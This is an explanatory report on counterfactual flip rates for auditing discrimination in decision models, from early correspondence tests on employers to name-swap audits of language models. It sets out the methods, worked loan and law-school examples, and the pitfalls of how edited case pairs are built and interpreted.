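# Counterfactual Flip Rates as a Measure of Fairness and Auditability

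## What a flip rate is and where the idea comes from

A counterfactual flip rate is the share of cases in which a model's decision about a person changes when someone edits a protected attribute, such as the race or sex that a name signals, and leaves the rest of the case alone. Auditors use it to look for discrimination in software that screens job applicants, sorts hospital patients, approves loans or grades employees. The rate is called "counterfactual" because it compares the model's decision with the one it would have made about the same case under a different name. Researchers first applied the measure to conventional classifiers, and more recently to language models, the systems behind chatbots, which read and answer in ordinary text.

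In this report, a model is any program that takes in a description of a case and returns an answer. Often the answer starts as a score, such as the estimated chance that a borrower will repay. Someone then sets a cut-off, and scores at or above it lead to one decision (such as approving the loan) while scores below it lead to the other (refusing it). Some language models write "yes" or "no" without producing a score first. A protected attribute is a characteristic that law or policy normally bars a decision-maker from using. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University list race, ethnicity, sex, religion, national origin and age as protected attributes in US employment, housing, lending and education, and add that US law has no rule against discrimination by caste.

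An edited pair is two versions of one case that are meant to differ only in the attribute under test. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, open with a typical one: two identical résumés, one from James Smith and the other from Jamal Washington. (Swapping a name is a much smaller thing than working out how a person's whole file would look had they been of another race, which researchers call a causal counterfactual.) Given N edited pairs,

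flip rate = (1/N) × the number of pairs whose two decisions differ.

### Ten loan applicants

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications from 0 to 100 and approves those that score 60 or above. An auditor takes ten old applications, five from women and five from men, changes the first name and pronouns on each to those of the other sex, and runs both versions through the model.

| Applicant | Sex on file | Score as filed | Decision | Score after edit | Decision after edit | Flip | Would repay |
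|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | 82 | approve | 80 | approve | no | yes |
| 2 | F | 71 | approve | 74 | approve | no | yes |
| 3 | F | 62 | approve | 57 | refuse | yes | no |
| 4 | F | 55 | refuse | 63 | approve | yes | yes |
| 5 | F | 38 | refuse | 41 | refuse | no | no |
| 6 | M | 88 | approve | 87 | approve | no | yes |
| 7 | M | 75 | approve | 72 | approve | no | yes |
| 8 | M | 61 | approve | 58 | refuse | yes | no |
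| 9 | M | 52 | refuse | 49 | refuse | no | yes |
| 10 | M | 33 | refuse | 35 | refuse | no | no |

Applicants 3, 4 and 8 get different decisions in the two versions, so the flip rate is 3/10, or 30%.

The edit moved all ten scores. Applicants 7 and 8 both lost three points, but only applicant 8 was close enough to 60 for the decision to flip. If the bank raises its cut-off to 65, the same twenty scores produce no flips. In real audits, too, scores can move without flipping decisions. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), a study of language models in medical allocation, reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash's decisions flipped in only 19% of cases when the attribute was being a caregiver, even though its probabilities moved further on average than those of any other model. Some of its starting probabilities were too far below the 0.5 cut-off for even a large increase to bring them over it.

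The table also serves to define three other measures that people often confuse with the flip rate:

- Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. On the applications as filed, the model approves three of five women and three of five men, so it holds here. The documentation of the Fairlearn software library, Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, gives several other names for it, including independence and statistical parity.
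- Calibration means equal real outcome rates across groups among people with the same score or category. Two of the three approved women would repay, and so would two of the three approved men. Among refused applicants it is one of two for each sex. So the decisions are calibrated.
- Accuracy is the share of decisions that turn out right, meaning that the model approved someone who would repay or refused someone who would not. It is 6/10 here, and three of five for each sex.

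The bank passes all three comparisons between men and women even though its flip rate is 30%. Both results can hold because the comparisons use one decision per person and group people by sex, while the flip rate compares two decisions about the same file.

### Matched applications under different names

Social scientists ran this kind of test on employers decades before anyone ran it on software. *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, a 2002 survey by Riach and Rich, traces it to Britain. In 1966 the research organisation Political and Economic Planning sent professional actors of different ethnic backgrounds, with matched qualifications, to apply for the same jobs. In 1969 Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke replaced the actors with letters. According to the encyclopedia entry *Correspondence Tests*, the names they used included John and Mary Robinson for the English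 applicants and Errol and Eva Gardiner for the West Indian ones.

Using letters dealt with a serious objection to using actors. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued that nobody could show that two testers were alike in everything but race, and critics had worried since 1969 that testers who knew the purpose of a study might act in ways that produced the expected result. A researcher can control a letter completely and publish it. But an employer would notice two identical letters, so Jowell and Prescott-Clarke wrote letters in different styles and alternated the styles between the groups so that the effects of style would cancel out on average. Experiments of this kind became known as correspondence experiments.

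In a Swedish experiment described in IZA World of Labor's *Correspondence testing studies*, researchers sent pairs of applications to 1,552 job openings, one from a majority applicant, "Erik Johansson", and one from a minority applicant, "Mohammed Said". Employers invited neither applicant to an interview in 1,030 cases, both in 239, only Erik in 217 and only Mohammed in 66. Researchers usually report such results as callback rates, which were 29% for Erik and 20% for Mohammed. They can also compute a flip rate, the share of openings where the two applicants got different answers. That happened in 217 + 66 = 283 cases, or about 18% of the openings.

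Riach and Rich called that sum total differential treatment and regarded it as a by-product of the experiment, because it mixes discrimination with ordinary randomness in hiring. In one set of tests on Austrian accountants, men and women got different answers nearly half the time with no apparent preference for either sex. Riach and Rich recommended reporting net discrimination, which subtracts the minority-only cases from the majority-only cases. Audits of models now often put the total first, although the people who developed the method on employers treated it as secondary. Unlike them, an auditor of a model can run the identical input again and see how often the decision changes anyway (the instability floor).

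Riach and Rich also disagreed with other researchers about how to count pairs in which neither applicant gets an interview. The Urban Institute counted them as equal treatment. Riach and Rich dropped them, because an employer may have rejected both applications before considering race or sex. They give a made-up example in which employers prefer men to women by two to one at every age but reject most 50-year-olds without considering their sex. A flip rate over all pairs would be 60% for 25-year-olds and 15% for 50-year-olds. Without the pairs in which both applicants were rejected, it would be 75% for both ages. The standard flip-rate formula keeps every pair in N, as the Urban Institute did, so a model that refuses nearly everyone will tend to have a low flip rate for that reason alone.

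The best-known American experiment measured the gap between groups and did not count changed decisions. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, randomly assigned White-sounding or African-American-sounding names to résumés and found that callback rates were 50% higher for the White-sounding names.

The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* argues that most such experiments are best understood as tests of blindness, that is, of whether the decision-maker directly uses the attribute. Even this interpretation is contested, because researchers can only vary signals of race, such as names, and not race itself. An employer might be reacting to how familiar a name is or to the social class it suggests.

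### Themis and causal discrimination

By 2014 researchers were adapting audits to software. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) discussed methods for detecting discrimination on internet platforms. The definition closest to today's flip rate came from software engineering. In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) built Themis, a tool that generates test cases for decision software, and distinguished two scores.

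The group discrimination score is the highest rate of favourable decisions in any group minus the lowest. If a program gives loans to 65% of purple people and 23% of green people, the score is 0.42. The causal discrimination score is the share of possible inputs for which changing only the chosen characteristics changes the output.

They wanted the causal score because the group score can miss things. A program that favours purple applicants in some cases and green applicants in others may have a group score of zero. So may a program that gives loans to a random 30% of purple applicants and to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings, although it plainly treats the two groups by different rules. The ten loan applicants show a milder version. Run all ten files as women and the model approves five; run all ten as men and it approves six. That is a group score of 10% against a causal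 score of 30%, because some of the flips cancel. Galhotra and colleagues proved that the group score can never exceed the causal score when both cover the full range of inputs. (A few of their measured scores break this rule, as estimates from samples can.)

They tested twenty versions of eight systems, trained on US census or German credit data. One was a decision tree that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 and was designed to prevent gender discrimination. Its group score for gender was 0.52%, so by that measure the design had worked, but its causal score for gender was 11.27%. For race, which the design did not address, the causal score was 38.40%.

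Running every possible input is out of the question for any realistic program, so Themis samples. The user supplies a schema (a list of the input fields and their allowed values), a confidence level and an acceptable error. Themis then does the following:

1. It draws an input uniformly at random from the schema and runs the program on it.
2. It changes the chosen characteristics, trying the other possible values until the output changes or no values remain.
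3. It updates p, the share of the r inputs so far for which some change altered the output.
4. Once it has reached a minimum number of inputs, it computes the error, z* × √(p(1 − p)/r), and stops if this is below the user's limit. Here z* depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%.

Without the minimum in step 4, Themis could stop almost immediately and report no discrimination, because if the first few inputs produced no flips, p and the calculated error would both be zero. The formula also shows how many inputs an estimate needs. With ten inputs and a rate of 30%, as in the loan example, the error is about 28 percentage points, which makes the estimate close to useless. Reducing the error to five points takes about 323 inputs. For a true rate of 2%, about 31 inputs are enough to reach five points, but that error is far too large for such a small rate, and reducing it to one point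 takes about 750.

Many inputs drawn uniformly describe people who are unlikely to exist. Galhotra and colleagues therefore defined a variant called apparent discrimination, which is the same score computed on a narrower set of inputs, such as a bank's actual customers. Most later audits also use real or realistic cases, so their flip rates depend on both the model and the cases chosen.

### The move to language models

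Language models make it easy to copy the correspondence experiment almost exactly, because they can read the same letters and résumés that employers do. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a language model to help write 70 yes-or-no questions on topics from mortgages to parole. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which produced 9,450 prompts for Anthropic's Claude 2.0. They recorded the model's probability of answering "yes" and estimated how far each attribute shifted it, rather than counting flips.

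In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and replaced names, pronouns and other cues. The models rated candidates from 1 to 5, so the researchers had to choose a cut-off to turn ratings into hiring decisions. When GPT-3.5 rated the original applications, changing the cut-off from 4 to 5 changed whether White or minority candidates had the higher selection rate, although the estimates were imprecise.

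Audits that report flip rates directly are now common. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had 18 language models grade call-centre workers from 3,000 real transcripts, with questions such as whether the worker greeted the customer. They found flip rates between 5.4% and 13.0%, though their edits covered tone and past performance scores as well as protected attributes. Basu and Chakraborty tested 11 models on ten kinds of decision. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency-room triage, found rates from 9.9% to 43.8% across five models. Parziale and Catolino (2025) extend the software-testing approach in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They specify each test's intent, context and acceptable threshold in advance, and compare free-text answers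 by meaning.

These numbers are less comparable than they look, because the tasks differ and so do the methods of counting. Suppose an auditor tries four names on one application, and the model approves it under three of them and refuses it under the fourth. Themis would count that application as one case of discrimination, because at least one change of name alters the decision. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues average over all pairs of values. Three of the six pairs of names are discordant (the two versions got different decisions), so they would count the same application as one half. The two methods give the same result when there are only two values.

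### Why auditors use it

The flip rate is appealing mainly because it requires so little information. Without the "would repay" column in the loan table, we couldn't calculate accuracy or calibration, but the flip rate would still be 30%. This matters because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and in hiring there may be no agreed right answer. Software testers normally need an independent source of correct outputs, which they call an oracle. Galhotra and colleagues pointed out that this test doesn't need one, because each output serves as the standard for the other. The auditor also doesn't need to see the model's code or internal workings.

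The auditor does not need to know anyone's real race or sex. Applicants had not reported their race or gender, so Gaebler and colleagues had to code both by hand from interview videos before comparing selection rates between groups. They could skip this step in the name-swapping experiment because they assigned the attributes themselves.

A model is also much easier to test than an employer. An auditor can give it two files that are identical except for the name without arousing suspicion, and can repeat the test thousands of times. With employers, researchers typically get one answer per vacancy, which is part of why the IZA article advises courts not to rely on correspondence tests alone as proof against a particular firm. *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect than it is in human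 decisions, provided regulators put suitable requirements in place. The minimum requirement for a flip-rate test is only that someone let the auditor submit cases and read the answers.

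## How the edited version of a case is made

Measuring a flip rate requires a second version of each case, which researchers make in three main ways. They can change the words that signal the attribute and keep the rest of the file. They can estimate what the whole file would have looked like had the person belonged to another group. Or they can match the person with a similar member of that group and compare the two decisions. A model's decision about the same person can flip under one method but not another, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the auditor made the pairs.

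Ruth, an invented applicant, earns $36,000 a year and asks a bank for a loan. The bank's model uses only salary and approves anyone who earns at least $40,000, so it refuses her. She wants to know whether it would have approved her if she were a man.

### Changing only the attribute

The attribute edit is the simplest method, and nearly all the audits of language models described so far used it. The auditor has to find and replace everything in the file that signals the attribute, such as names, pronouns, titles and phrases like "a 54-year-old woman". Missing even one pronoun can make the file inconsistent, for example by saying that a man finished "her" degree.

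Here the edit changes Ruth to Paul and leaves the salary at $36,000. The model refuses Paul too, so the decision does not flip. No attribute edit could flip this model's decision, because the model never reads the name.

Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, object that Themis and similar tools can show that a model doesn't use an attribute directly, but the model may still harm a group through features correlated with that attribute (proxies). If the bank's female applicants earn less because employers underpay women, a rule about salary turns away more women, and swapping names will not reveal it.

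### Regenerating the whole case

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a test that lets the rest of the file change as well. A model is counterfactually fair if its decision about a person is the same in the actual world and in a world where that person had belonged to a different group. Formally, for every decision y and every other value a′ of the attribute,

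P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Here Ŷ is the model's decision, A is the protected attribute, X is the set of other recorded features, and U is the set of background variables, which are unrecorded facts about the person that the attribute does not influence. Ŷ(a′, U) is the decision the model would have made if A had been a′ and everything A influences had changed to match. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) explains the definition more plainly as a comparison of two hypothetical people with identical background variables who differ only in how the attribute is set.

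To compute the right-hand side, the auditor needs a causal model, meaning a set of equations that say how each recorded feature arises from its causes. Suppose that salary, in thousands of dollars, follows

salary = 30 + u + 8 (if the person is a man),

where u covers everything else that affects the person's pay. The calculation then takes three steps, which have standard names:

1. Abduction: work out the background variables from the file. Ruth earns 36 and is a woman, so u = 6.
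2. Action: set the attribute to its new value. Ruth is now a man, and u is still 6.
3. Prediction: recompute everything the attribute influences. The salary becomes 30 + 6 + 8 = 44.

The bank approves a man who earns $44,000, so under this method the decision flips.

Kusner and colleagues illustrated the method with a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. A school wants to predict applicants' first-year grades from their entrance exam score (the LSAT), their earlier grade-point average (GPA), and possibly their race and sex. The researchers believed that social factors had biased all three of the academic measures. So they assumed that each student has an unobserved level of "knowledge", K, which is independent of race and sex, and that the measures depend on K, race (R) and sex (S) as follows:

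- K is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.
- GPA is normally distributed with mean b₁ + w₁K + r₁R + s₁S.
- LSAT follows a Poisson distribution (one normally used for counts) with mean exp(b₂ + w₂K + r₂R + s₂S).
- First-year grade is normally distributed with mean w₃K + r₃R + s₃S and variance 1.

They estimated the weights from the data. For a Black student, abduction means estimating K from the student's results, given that the student is Black. If being Black lowers the LSAT score under the fitted weights, the same score implies more knowledge than it would for a White student. The results don't determine K exactly, so this step gives a range of possible values with their probabilities. Action changes R from Black to White and keeps K and S the same. Prediction draws a new GPA and LSAT score from the equations, using the old K and the new R. The auditor can then give the original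 and regenerated versions of the student to any model that predicts first-year grades and compare the predictions.

Kusner and colleagues tested two ordinary regressions this way, one using every feature and one without race and sex. A counterfactually fair model's predictions would have the same distribution for the original and regenerated students. Changing race shifted the predictions of both models, although less for the one without race. Changing sex made almost no difference, because the fitted equations gave men and women similar weights (0.93 and 1.06 for GPA, and 1.1 for both on the LSAT). So a model that doesn't use race will pass every test that edits only the race field, but it can still fail to be counterfactually fair.

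They also proved that a model is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the attribute doesn't influence. In the law school data, the only variables that qualified were estimates such as K. A predictor built on K alone had a typical error of 0.929, compared with 0.873 for the regression that used every feature.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose a second bank knows about the pay gap and adds $8,000 to every woman's salary before it applies the $40,000 cut-off. It approves Ruth, whose adjusted salary is $44,000. If an auditor changes her name to Paul and leaves the salary at $36,000, the bank refuses, so the attribute edit produces a flip. But her causal counterfactual is a man who earns $44,000, and the bank approves him, so that comparison produces none. (Whether a bank ought to make such an adjustment is a separate question.)

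Kusner and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge that group. A linear model that also takes race as an input can separate aggression from the group's preference for red, which makes its prices counterfactually fair. An auditor who edited the race field but kept the car red would still see the price change.

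The answer depends on the equations. Suppose men earn 10% more than comparable women, instead of a flat $8,000 more. Ruth's male counterpart then earns $39,600 and the bank refuses him, so the decision no longer flips. An economist with enough salary records might be able to choose between those two equations, but no record can show what Ruth herself would have earned as a man. Kusner and colleagues accept that assumptions of this kind are generally impossible to falsify, even with experimental data, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. They advise treating causal models as provisional.

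In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) describe the causal model as a view of the problem that experts and affected people can agree on, with no ground truth to check it against. They still prefer regenerating the case to editing the attribute alone. They argue that race and sex have shaped people's opportunities for generations, so a comparison that holds salary fixed takes the effect of sex on salary for granted. In their example, a bank refuses a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. Their equations give her male counterpart a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852.

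They also think one pair is too little evidence for a claim of discrimination. So they find the k women in the bank's records most like her and the k men most like her counterfactual, and subtract the men's refusal rate from the women's. For example, if the bank had refused 12 of 15 such women and 6 of 15 such men, the difference would be 0.40, with a lower 95% confidence limit of about 0.13. That would count as evidence of discrimination even if the bank had refused both the woman and her counterfactual.

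Researchers also do not all agree on what "counterfactual" should mean here. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) applies a different kind of counterfactual to the law school data and reports that the choice of counterfactual can change the implications for the models people use.

### Matching people across groups

FlipTest avoids causal equations. Black and colleagues used a technique called optimal transport to match people who hold similar positions in the two groups, then looked at how the model treats them.

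Take n women and n men who applied to the same bank. An optimal transport map f pairs each woman with exactly one man, using every man once, in the way that minimises the average cost

(1/n) × the sum of c(x, f(x)) over all women x,

where c says how different two people are. Black and colleagues added up the differences between two people on every feature and squared the total. The flipset is the set of women who received a different decision from their counterparts. It has two parts:

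- The positive flipset contains the women who got the favourable decision while their counterparts didn't.
- The negative flipset contains the women who didn't get it while their counterparts did.

Suppose four women, including Ruth, and four men apply to the first bank, which looks only at salary. The men earn $31,000, $39,000, $47,000 and $60,000. The table shows which man each method compares with each woman. It includes a simpler method that picks the man with the closest salary, even if he is also matched with another woman.

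| Woman's salary | Decision | Attribute edit | Nearest man | FlipTest counterpart | Causal counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | refuse | 28, refuse | 31, refuse | 31, refuse | 36, refuse |
| 36 (Ruth) | refuse | 36, refuse | 39, refuse | 39, refuse | 44, **approve** |
| 38 | refuse | 38, refuse | 39, refuse | 47, **approve** | 46, **approve** |
| 52 | approve | 52, approve | 47, approve | 60, approve | 60, approve |
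| Flips | | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Ruth's decision flips only under the causal method. She is the second-lowest earner among the women, and FlipTest matches her with the second-lowest earner among the men, who earns $39,000. Under the causal equation, Ruth would have earned $44,000 as a man, whether or not a man with that income applied. The man who earns $39,000 is also the closest match for the woman who earns $38,000, but optimal transport can use him only once, so it matches her with the man who earns $47,000.

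Black and colleagues proved that the positive and negative flipsets are the same size exactly when demographic parity holds. In the table, the negative flipset has one member and the positive flipset has none. This difference of one equals the difference in approvals, which went to two men and one woman.

Flipsets can also show how a model treats people within a group when the groups' totals look fair. Black and colleagues tested a hiring model that used only work experience and hair length, on invented data in which women tended to have longer hair. It hired 27% of the men and 30% of the women. But of 10,000 women, 715 were rejected although their counterparts were hired, and 1,215 were hired although their counterparts were rejected. The 715, who made up the negative flipset, tended to have shorter hair and more experience than the average woman. The model used hair length to bring the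 hiring rates closer together, at the expense of short-haired women. An auditor could not have found this by editing a sex field, because the model had none.

Exact matching is slow for large groups, and the matches can change a lot when the sample changes. Black and colleagues therefore trained a pair of neural networks (a generative adversarial network) to approximate the map. One network turns a woman's features into those of a man, and its training penalises results that don't resemble the real men or that are far from the woman's original features.

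This approximation produces some flips by mistake. One test used two groups of 10,000 that were identical in every feature the model could use, so a perfect map would have produced almost no flips. The approximate map produced 167 in one direction and 148 in the other, about 3% of the people who could have flipped each way. The model was made unusually erratic to provoke such errors, so 3% is probably too high, but a flipset of that size is weak evidence of anything.

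#### The comparison on the law school data

Black and colleagues compared FlipTest with the causal method on the law school data. They built a classifier that predicted whether an applicant would finish in the top or bottom half of the class. They then made two White counterparts for each Black applicant, one with the equations of Kusner and colleagues and one with the FlipTest map. The negative flipset had 811 people with the causal equations and 835 with FlipTest, and both positive flipsets were empty. Black and colleagues concluded that FlipTest can give nearly the same results without a causal model.

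That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. According to the paper's appendix, the classifier did not predict the top half for any Black applicant, so the positive flipsets had to be empty because no Black applicant had a favourable prediction to lose. The negative flipsets count how many White counterparts the classifier placed in the top half, and two quite different methods could easily produce similar counts. The classifier also used race directly, with a negative weight for Black applicants, so some of the flips may have come from the race field alone.

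The causal equations changed LSAT scores by about 1.9 standard deviations on average, while FlipTest changed them by about 1.4. FlipTest's flipset also contained Black applicants with higher grades and scores. A better comparison would use a classifier that makes both kinds of prediction about Black applicants, and would report how many people appear in both flipsets.

#### Nearest-neighbour tests

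Some commercial and open tools offer a "flip test" that works like the "nearest man" column. AWS's *Counterfactual Fliptest (FT)* describes the version in Amazon's SageMaker Clarify. For each member of the disfavoured group, the software finds the most similar members of the favoured group and checks whether the model gave them a different prediction. The result is

FT = (F⁺ − F⁻) / n,

where n is the size of the disfavoured group, F⁺ is the number of its members who got the unfavourable outcome while their neighbours got the favourable one, and F⁻ is the number for whom it was the other way round. FT runs from −1 to +1.

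Despite its name, FT is not a flip rate. Like the net figure that Riach and Rich recommended, it lets differences in opposite directions cancel. The notation is also a trap. Amazon's F⁺ counts people who did worse than their match, whereas the F⁺ of Black and colleagues counts people who did better. (Amazon has closed Clarify to new customers, according to AWS's *Specificity difference (SD)*.)

Nearest-neighbour tests also depend heavily on the size of the dataset. If few men applied, the nearest man may be nothing like Ruth. In *ComplAI*, De, Panchanan and Gudipudi (2022) try to solve this by making small changes to real cases that reverse the model's decision, then searching for matches among both the real cases and these artificial ones. This gives closer matches, but the artificial cases will tend to sit near the cut-off, where decisions flip most easily, so the result may partly reflect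 how the software made them. De and colleagues also take the absolute value of F⁺ − F⁻, so the result doesn't show which group did worse.

### What swapping a name tests

An auditor can choose between these methods for a file with a few numerical fields. A causal counterfactual is harder to make for a résumé or a medical note. For a résumé, the auditor would have to model how race affected the person's school, first job, hobbies and writing style, and then rewrite the document to match. Auditors of language models therefore swap a name or a phrase instead.

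In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) change a one-line description of the patient in invented medical cases. They say this tests whether the decision stays the same when the string changes, and is not a causal counterfactual. One reason is that everything else in the file stays as it was, including features that the attribute may have influenced. The other is that a name is only one of the signals by which people recognise race, and it carries other information as well. Kusner and colleagues make a similar point about experiments that randomise names on job applications, which they interpret as changing one aspect of race, how others perceive it.

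An auditor can answer the narrower question with far fewer assumptions, and nobody needs to agree on equations first. If the files are identical apart from the name, and the decision changes more often than it does when the auditor runs the same file twice, then the name is affecting the decision. It is harder to show that the decision depends on race and not just on that particular name, and how hard depends largely on how carefully the auditor writes the edits.

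### Labels, names and other cues

The most direct edit is an explicit label, such as "the applicant is a Black man". This identifies the group unambiguously, but few real résumés include such a label. A name is more realistic but indicates the group less clearly. Auditors have also used dialect, religious phrases and records of earlier conversations.

Many audits use only one of these cues and describe the result as the model's treatment of a group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of cue matters. They used questions from users seeking medical, salary or legal advice, chosen so that the right answer didn't depend on race or gender. They signalled the user's race in four ways: a note giving the user's first name, a note explicitly stating the user's race, a translation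 of the question into African American Vernacular English, and a transcript of a real group member's earlier conversation. In all, they ran 14.8 million prompts on three models: LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2.

For each question they measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from its answer with no cue. They then calculated how closely these changes agreed between two cues for the same racial group:

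| Cues for the same group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other kinds of cue | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

The agreement between name lists in the top row is probably mostly the effect of adding a note with any name in it, because the correlation between Black and White names was also about 0.99. The top row is therefore weak evidence that names are a dependable signal of race. Across all cues, the kind of cue Tonneau and colleagues used affected answers more than the race it signalled. Answers for Black and White users given the same kind of cue correlated at 0.98, while answers for the same group given different kinds of cue correlated at only 0.66.

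This affected their conclusions about bias. Names and conversations showed little or no average difference between Black and White users, while dialect and explicit labels often did. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 gave more favourable answers to Black users with some cues and to White users with others. They traced the inconsistency partly to how strongly each cue signals the group to the model, and partly to other features of the language that come with it. An auditor who had tested only names could have reported no average gap where one who used dialect would have found one. (These are averages, so they could also hide individual flips that cancel out.)

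Stronger cues can also raise the flip rate. To test ethnicity in their call-centre transcripts, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues first changed only the worker's name, for instance from John to Sathya. In a separate test, they also added linguistic cues, such as a few words of Spanish for a Hispanic worker. The average flip rate across 18 models was 6.02% with names alone and 9.71% with the added cues. They also tested religion with names alone, such as Daniel and Imran, and with names plus phrases like "Inshallah" or "God bless".

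The added words also change how the worker talks to the customer, which is what the models were grading, so some of the extra flips may be reactions to an unexpected change of language and not to ethnicity. The higher figure may still be the truer measure of ethnic bias, because a name alone is easy to overlook. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues reported both rates, so readers can see how much the result depends on the cue.

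#### Which names to use

A name usually signals several things at once. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues give changing Michael to Priya as an example of a gender edit, but this also changes the worker's apparent ethnicity, so a flip could come from either change. Names go in and out of fashion, so an applicant called Gary sounds decades older than one called Liam. A name can also suggest a social class, which was already a problem for the correspondence experiments.

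An auditor can limit this by choosing names that were about equally common among people born in the same years. The auditor can also measure what remains by swapping names within a group, such as two White-sounding names that suggest different classes. If these swaps flip about as many decisions as swaps between Black-sounding and White-sounding names, there is little reason to attribute the flips to race.

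Using only one name per group makes it impossible to tell the effect of the group from the effect of the name. If every Black applicant is called Tyrone, a model's odd reaction to "Tyrone" will look like a reaction to race. Tonneau and colleagues took 50 names for each combination of race and gender from each of three published sources. They chose the names most strongly associated with each race, and used US Social Security records to find how often men and women had each name. Such names signal race more clearly, but they tend to be untypical of the group, since many Black Americans have names that suggest no particular race.

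### Checking the edits

An edit can change more than the auditor intended, so each pair needs checking before it goes to the model. For simple swaps, software can list every word that differs between the two versions, and any word on the list that the auditor didn't mean to change is a mistake.

Rewritten text has to be checked for changes in meaning. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues had another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, check that each edited transcript still meant the same as the original. They retried failed edits up to three times and kept only the pairs that passed. Tonneau and colleagues used a language model to translate their questions into African American Vernacular English and had a native speaker review the results. The automated check is much cheaper for thousands of long transcripts, but the checker may miss the same things as the models under test. Discarding failures also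 removes from the sample the transcripts that are hardest to edit cleanly.

Even two versions with the same meaning can differ in ways that affect a language model, such as length or word order. Bellibatlu and colleagues took several precautions against this:

- The description of the patient always has the same grammatical form, and the clinical story never changes.
- Every version fills in every slot (race, sex, age, insurance and command of English), and the slots have matching word counts. They adopted this rule after an earlier design had mixed up the effect of limited English with the effect of different wording.
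- The system they test works in several stages and orders laboratory tests along the way. A given test returns the same result whatever the description says.
- The design includes three control edits: a sham attribute, a rare word, and no change at all.

Many audits of disability break the rule about slots by adding a sentence to only one version, such as a remark that the person uses a screen reader. A flip might then come from the disability or from the extra sentence. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length to the other version would remove most of that doubt. The control with a rare word addresses a related problem. Names common among minorities are often rarer in a model's training text, and a rare word might change the model's output wherever it appears.

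A clean edit can still produce a case that makes no sense, such as when "man" is changed to "woman" in the notes of a patient with an enlarged prostate. Black and colleagues object to simple attribute edits partly because a model's answer to an input unlike anything in its training data may be weak evidence of how it behaves in use. An advantage of matching is that their counterparts are meant to resemble real members of the other group. An auditor who edits text has to find and remove the impossible combinations.

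Other combinations are possible but change the medical question. For example, a 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test that a man with the same pain does not. Before their runs, Bellibatlu and colleagues listed such pairs of attribute and task, recorded which direction of difference a doctor could defend, and excluded the pairs from any claim about bias. Making the list in advance matters because an auditor who has already seen the flips can nearly always think of a medical reason for some of them.

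## When a decision should stay the same after an edit

If a model recommends an interview for James Smith and rejects the same résumé from Jamal Washington, most people would call that unfair. An auditor who counts the flip as evidence of bias is relying on an argument with several steps:

1. The two versions differ only in the attribute.
2. The attribute is irrelevant to the decision.
3. The model decided differently because of the attribute.
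4. So the model treated someone unfairly.

All four steps look reasonable for the two résumés, though even in this case the flip doesn't show which decision was the mistake, since perhaps neither man was qualified. But each step fails in some cases that auditors encounter, and a flip rate includes those cases along with the others.

### Edits that should change the answer

A blood test shows 12.5 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre. Doctors usually diagnose anaemia below 13 in men and below 12 in women, so this result is low for a man and normal for a woman. If an auditor changes "a 60-year-old man" to "a 60-year-old woman" and leaves the number alone, a model that decides who has anaemia ought to flip. If it doesn't, it is wrong about one of the two patients. But if the patient has a broken wrist and the model is deciding how soon to give pain relief, the same edit shouldn't change anything.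 Sex is relevant to one of these decisions and not to the other, so an auditor has to judge relevance for each decision separately. (A causal counterfactual would mostly avoid the problem with the blood test, because it would lower the haemoglobin when it changed the man into a woman.)

A flip rate is hard to interpret when it mixes cases where the decision should change with cases where it should stay the same. Suppose an auditor tests 100 pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's sex, and for medical reasons the decision should change in 10 of them. A model that decides every case correctly flips on those 10, so its flip rate is 10%. A model that misses those 10 and flips on 10 others also has a flip rate of 10%. A model that never flips has a flip rate of 0% but gets 10 pairs wrong.

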